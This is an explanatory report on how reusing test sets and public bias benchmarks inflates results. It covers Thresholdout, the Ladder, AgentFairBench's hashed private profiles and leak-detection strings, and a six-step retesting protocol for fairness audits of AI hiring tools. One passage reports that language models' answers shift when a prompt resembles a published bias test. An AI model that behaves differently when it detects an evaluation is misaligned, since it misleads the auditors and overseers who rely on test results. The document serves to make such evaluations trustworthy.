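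Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated an extreme case in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 records for developing a prediction rule and another 10,000 for testing it. Every record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels better than a coin toss. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule scored over 63 percent on the test records, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. The analyst had used the test records only to check individual attributes, but this made them unreliable for testing the final rule.

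### Two ways to reuse a test safely

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, in which the developer can query the hidden test data only through a program. Suppose the developer measures a gap of 0.2 points on their own files, and the program's threshold for a difference between that gap and the hidden one is 1 point. If the gap on the hidden files is 0.6 points, the program returns the developer's own figure, 0.2, which reveals only that the two roughly agree. If the hidden gap is 1.9 points, the program adds random noise, returns a figure such as 2.1, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, the program returns no more figures.

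The guarantee holds only if the hidden cases are independent random draws from the population of interest. A test with thousands of files but only five names per group doesn't meet this condition, because the same few names appear on all the files. By the paper's formula, the guarantee would also require more than 100 million pairs to give 20 answers accurate to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The paper's experiment worked with far less data, but without the formal guarantee. For a name-swap test, writing new files for each retest is more practical, since 20 new sets of 9,200 pairs come to only 184,000 pairs.

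Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their score each time. Their method publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so teams learn nothing from small, lucky gains. They suggest that this may explain why reusing a test is often harmless, because developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the method.

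The Ladder keeps developers from building on small fluctuations. It wouldn't prevent the lucky pass in the worked example, because a result two standard errors too low would be a big enough change to publish. It also assumes a single score, but a developer fixing a hiring tool may track separate gaps for race, gender, each combination of the two, and several cues.

Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this kind of protection weakens as the number of criteria grows. They deliberately exploited the feedback from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. In 95 percent of trials with feedback on each criterion, their entry ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data. With only one overall score, this happened in 49 percent of trials. They used up to 32,768 submissions and did not establish how often the problem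 arises in ordinary development.

Developers still need the separate gaps to find out what is wrong. They can measure these gaps on material set aside for development, while the final test returns only a pass or a fail.

### Why repeated testing often works

Reusing a test set during ordinary development has turned out to be safer than the theory suggests. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text models. In each run they tried 30 settings, then compared the best one on the test set with the best one on separate data. Choosing on the test set significantly inflated the scores on all five benchmarks. But in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark that they report in most detail, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On one image benchmark, both methods chose the same settings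 nearly half the time. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Fregonara and colleagues also describe earlier studies that built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on one and 11 to 14 percent on the other, largely because the new images differed from the old ones. Models that did better on the old tests still did better on the new ones, so developers had made real progress while reusing the same tests. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting.

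This is good evidence that repeated testing can lead to real improvement, but the studies mainly show that rankings remain reliable, and a fairness retest usually has a pass mark. If every vendor's measured gap is 1 point too small, the ranking is still correct, but some vendors will pass that should have failed. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) links safer reuse of benchmarks to having more possible answers, so retesting may be less reliable for hiring screens, which often have only two.

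A pass is also more trustworthy when a larger share of the attempted fixes work. In the worked example, a fix that closes the gap completely passes the significance test 95 percent of the time, and a useless one passes 2 percent of the time. If a quarter of the attempted fixes work, 94 percent of those that pass actually work. If only one in 100 works, 32 percent of those that pass do. A developer who tries a few fixes with a good reason behind each can therefore trust a pass more than one who tries hundreds of random rewordings.

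Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," as quoted in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks of language models' general ability have lost much of their value in this way. The law applies only if developers have a reason to improve the measure and can do so without improving what it stands for, although it is often quoted against any repeated test. Removing names, for example, can improve the result of a name-swap test without making the tool fairer. A test that also varies other cues and checks that the tool still recognizes qualified candidates leaves fewer such shortcuts, so developers who work toward it are more likely to make the tool fairer.

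To test directly whether developers have overfitted models to name-swap tests, researchers could compare well-known audit names with equally distinctive names that no audit has used. Morla and colleagues could not make this comparison in AgentFairBench because their 30 names include Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal but no matching set of unused names. Gao and Kreiss found that models' answers can shift when a prompt resembles a published bias test, but their finding concerns prompts, not names. Neither study shows whether the small gaps in recent models depend on the familiar names.

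### What field audits do differently

Employers in a correspondence audit can't practice for it. They don't know which application is the test, they can't retry until they pass, and the next audit uses different applicants. Decision-makers do sometimes suspect an audit, as in the studies by Weichselbaumer and by Balfe and colleagues. But a model developer can run a public name-swap test as often as they like and read every answer. A firm that knows when an audit is coming can also behave differently while it lasts. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) connect this risk to rules requiring auditors to give notice.

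New test material makes results from different rounds harder to compare, as happened in HUD's housing studies. Tests of models can avoid this problem if the developer keeps the old version of the tool. The researcher can then run both versions on the same new files and names, so any difference between their gaps can't come from the change of material.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) state in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that public audits by outsiders change what vendors do, and cite audits of face-classification software. If a vendor's software then does better on the same photographs, that shows the vendor responded, but not that the software works better on other faces.

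The housing studies provide only weak evidence that audits reduced discrimination. Outright refusals became much rarer between 1977 and 2012, but laws, attitudes and the way people look for homes may also have changed over those years, and there was no comparable market without audits.

New York City's hiring law relies on publicity to influence employers. A regulator could test whether publicity works by auditing a large group of employers, publishing the results for a randomly chosen half, and auditing them all again with new applications. If the gap fell more among the named employers, publication would be the likely reason.

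### AgentFairBench's private profiles

Morla and colleagues built some protection against overfitting into AgentFairBench. Besides the 48 profiles of applicants and patients that anyone can download, they wrote 36 private ones, 12 each for hiring, lending and emergency care. Developers test their own models on the public profiles and submit the results. If the maintainers have access to the model, they run it on the private profiles and label the result as verified. Other entries get a lower label. All the results in the paper, including the researchers' own, have the lowest label, self-reported.

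Keeping a test secret also means that outsiders can't tell whether the maintainers changed it after seeing a result. The researchers therefore published a *hash*, a short code calculated from a text, for each private profile and for the whole file. Any change to the text almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work out an unknown text from its code. If the maintainers later show the profiles to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the codes and confirm that nobody has changed the profiles. The researchers also published the rules for writing the profiles and the mix of easy and difficult cases. The paper acknowledges that none of this shows that the private profiles are good.

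They also attached a distinctive string of characters to every private profile. The string also appears in the public repository. If a model reproduces it and the model's developers never had access to that repository, someone may have leaked the private profiles. The check can't detect a leak if the model learned from a paraphrase without the string.

AgentFairBench has two weaknesses as a retest. The paper publishes all 30 names and describes no private ones, so a developer who had tuned a model to those names could also pass on the private profiles. The private set is also small, with only 12 profiles per field, each run three times. At that size, an ineffective fix for a moderate bias would pass on its first attempt about half the time, judging by the researchers' simulations.

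### A protocol for retesting

*Held-out test material* consists of names, files and prompt templates that the people developing a fix never see. A team that has this material can use it to retest the model after each fix.

1. Before trying any fix, divide the names, files and templates at random into development and held-out material. Random division keeps the held-out names from differing systematically in class or familiarity. There is no shortage of names, since Nayeem and Rafiei found thousands with clear demographic associations in Florida's voter records alone.

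2. Write down the pass rule and the number of held-out tests allowed. Even an equivalence test needs a limit. It passes a fix whose true gap equals the margin up to 5 percent of the time, so at least one of 20 such fixes could pass up to 64 percent of the time. A team that allows five attempts can keep the total risk near 5 percent by requiring the 98 percent confidence interval, instead of the 90 percent one, to lie inside the margin.

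3. Use the development material as often as necessary, with results for every group, cue and template. Then stop changing the fix before running the held-out test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same order for tuning prompts: settle on a final shortlist, then report results from a separate pool of examples.

4. Include a version of the tool with a planted disparity, and don't tell the person analyzing the results which version it is. The disparity should be only slightly larger than the margin. AgentFairBench's software has to detect a planted penalty of 25 points on a 100-point scale, which shows that the calculations work. But the gaps its researchers found in hiring were below 3 points, so this check says little about sensitivity to gaps of that size.

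5. Give the developers only a pass or a fail. If they need to know why a fix failed, release the details and move that material to the development set, then use new names, files and templates for the next attempt. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets for this purpose, so that each can become development data after its round.

6. Record every attempt, including the failures, with the model version, prompt and date, and publish the number of attempts with the result. A pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the twentieth. Selective reporting of the kind Messing described on Chatbot Arena also tends to favor large companies, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

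Testing has to continue while the tool is in use, because the provider may update the model and the employer may change the prompt. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue that researchers can't write résumés by hand fast enough to test a system each time a company retrains it. They use language models to write the résumés, and they recommend scoring them with a different family of models, since a model may give higher scores to text in its own style. The employer should also track how often the tool selects real applicants from each group, because a developer can't tune a fix to future applicants.

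Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a tool has no gap and the employer tests it every month at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result in a year is 46 percent. In Yashwant and colleagues' demonstration, one of the borderline warnings was for the neutral baseline, which carried no group signal. A developer who corrects a gap that doesn't exist will create one in the other direction. Repeating the test on new material and acting only if both results are significant reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 3 percent.
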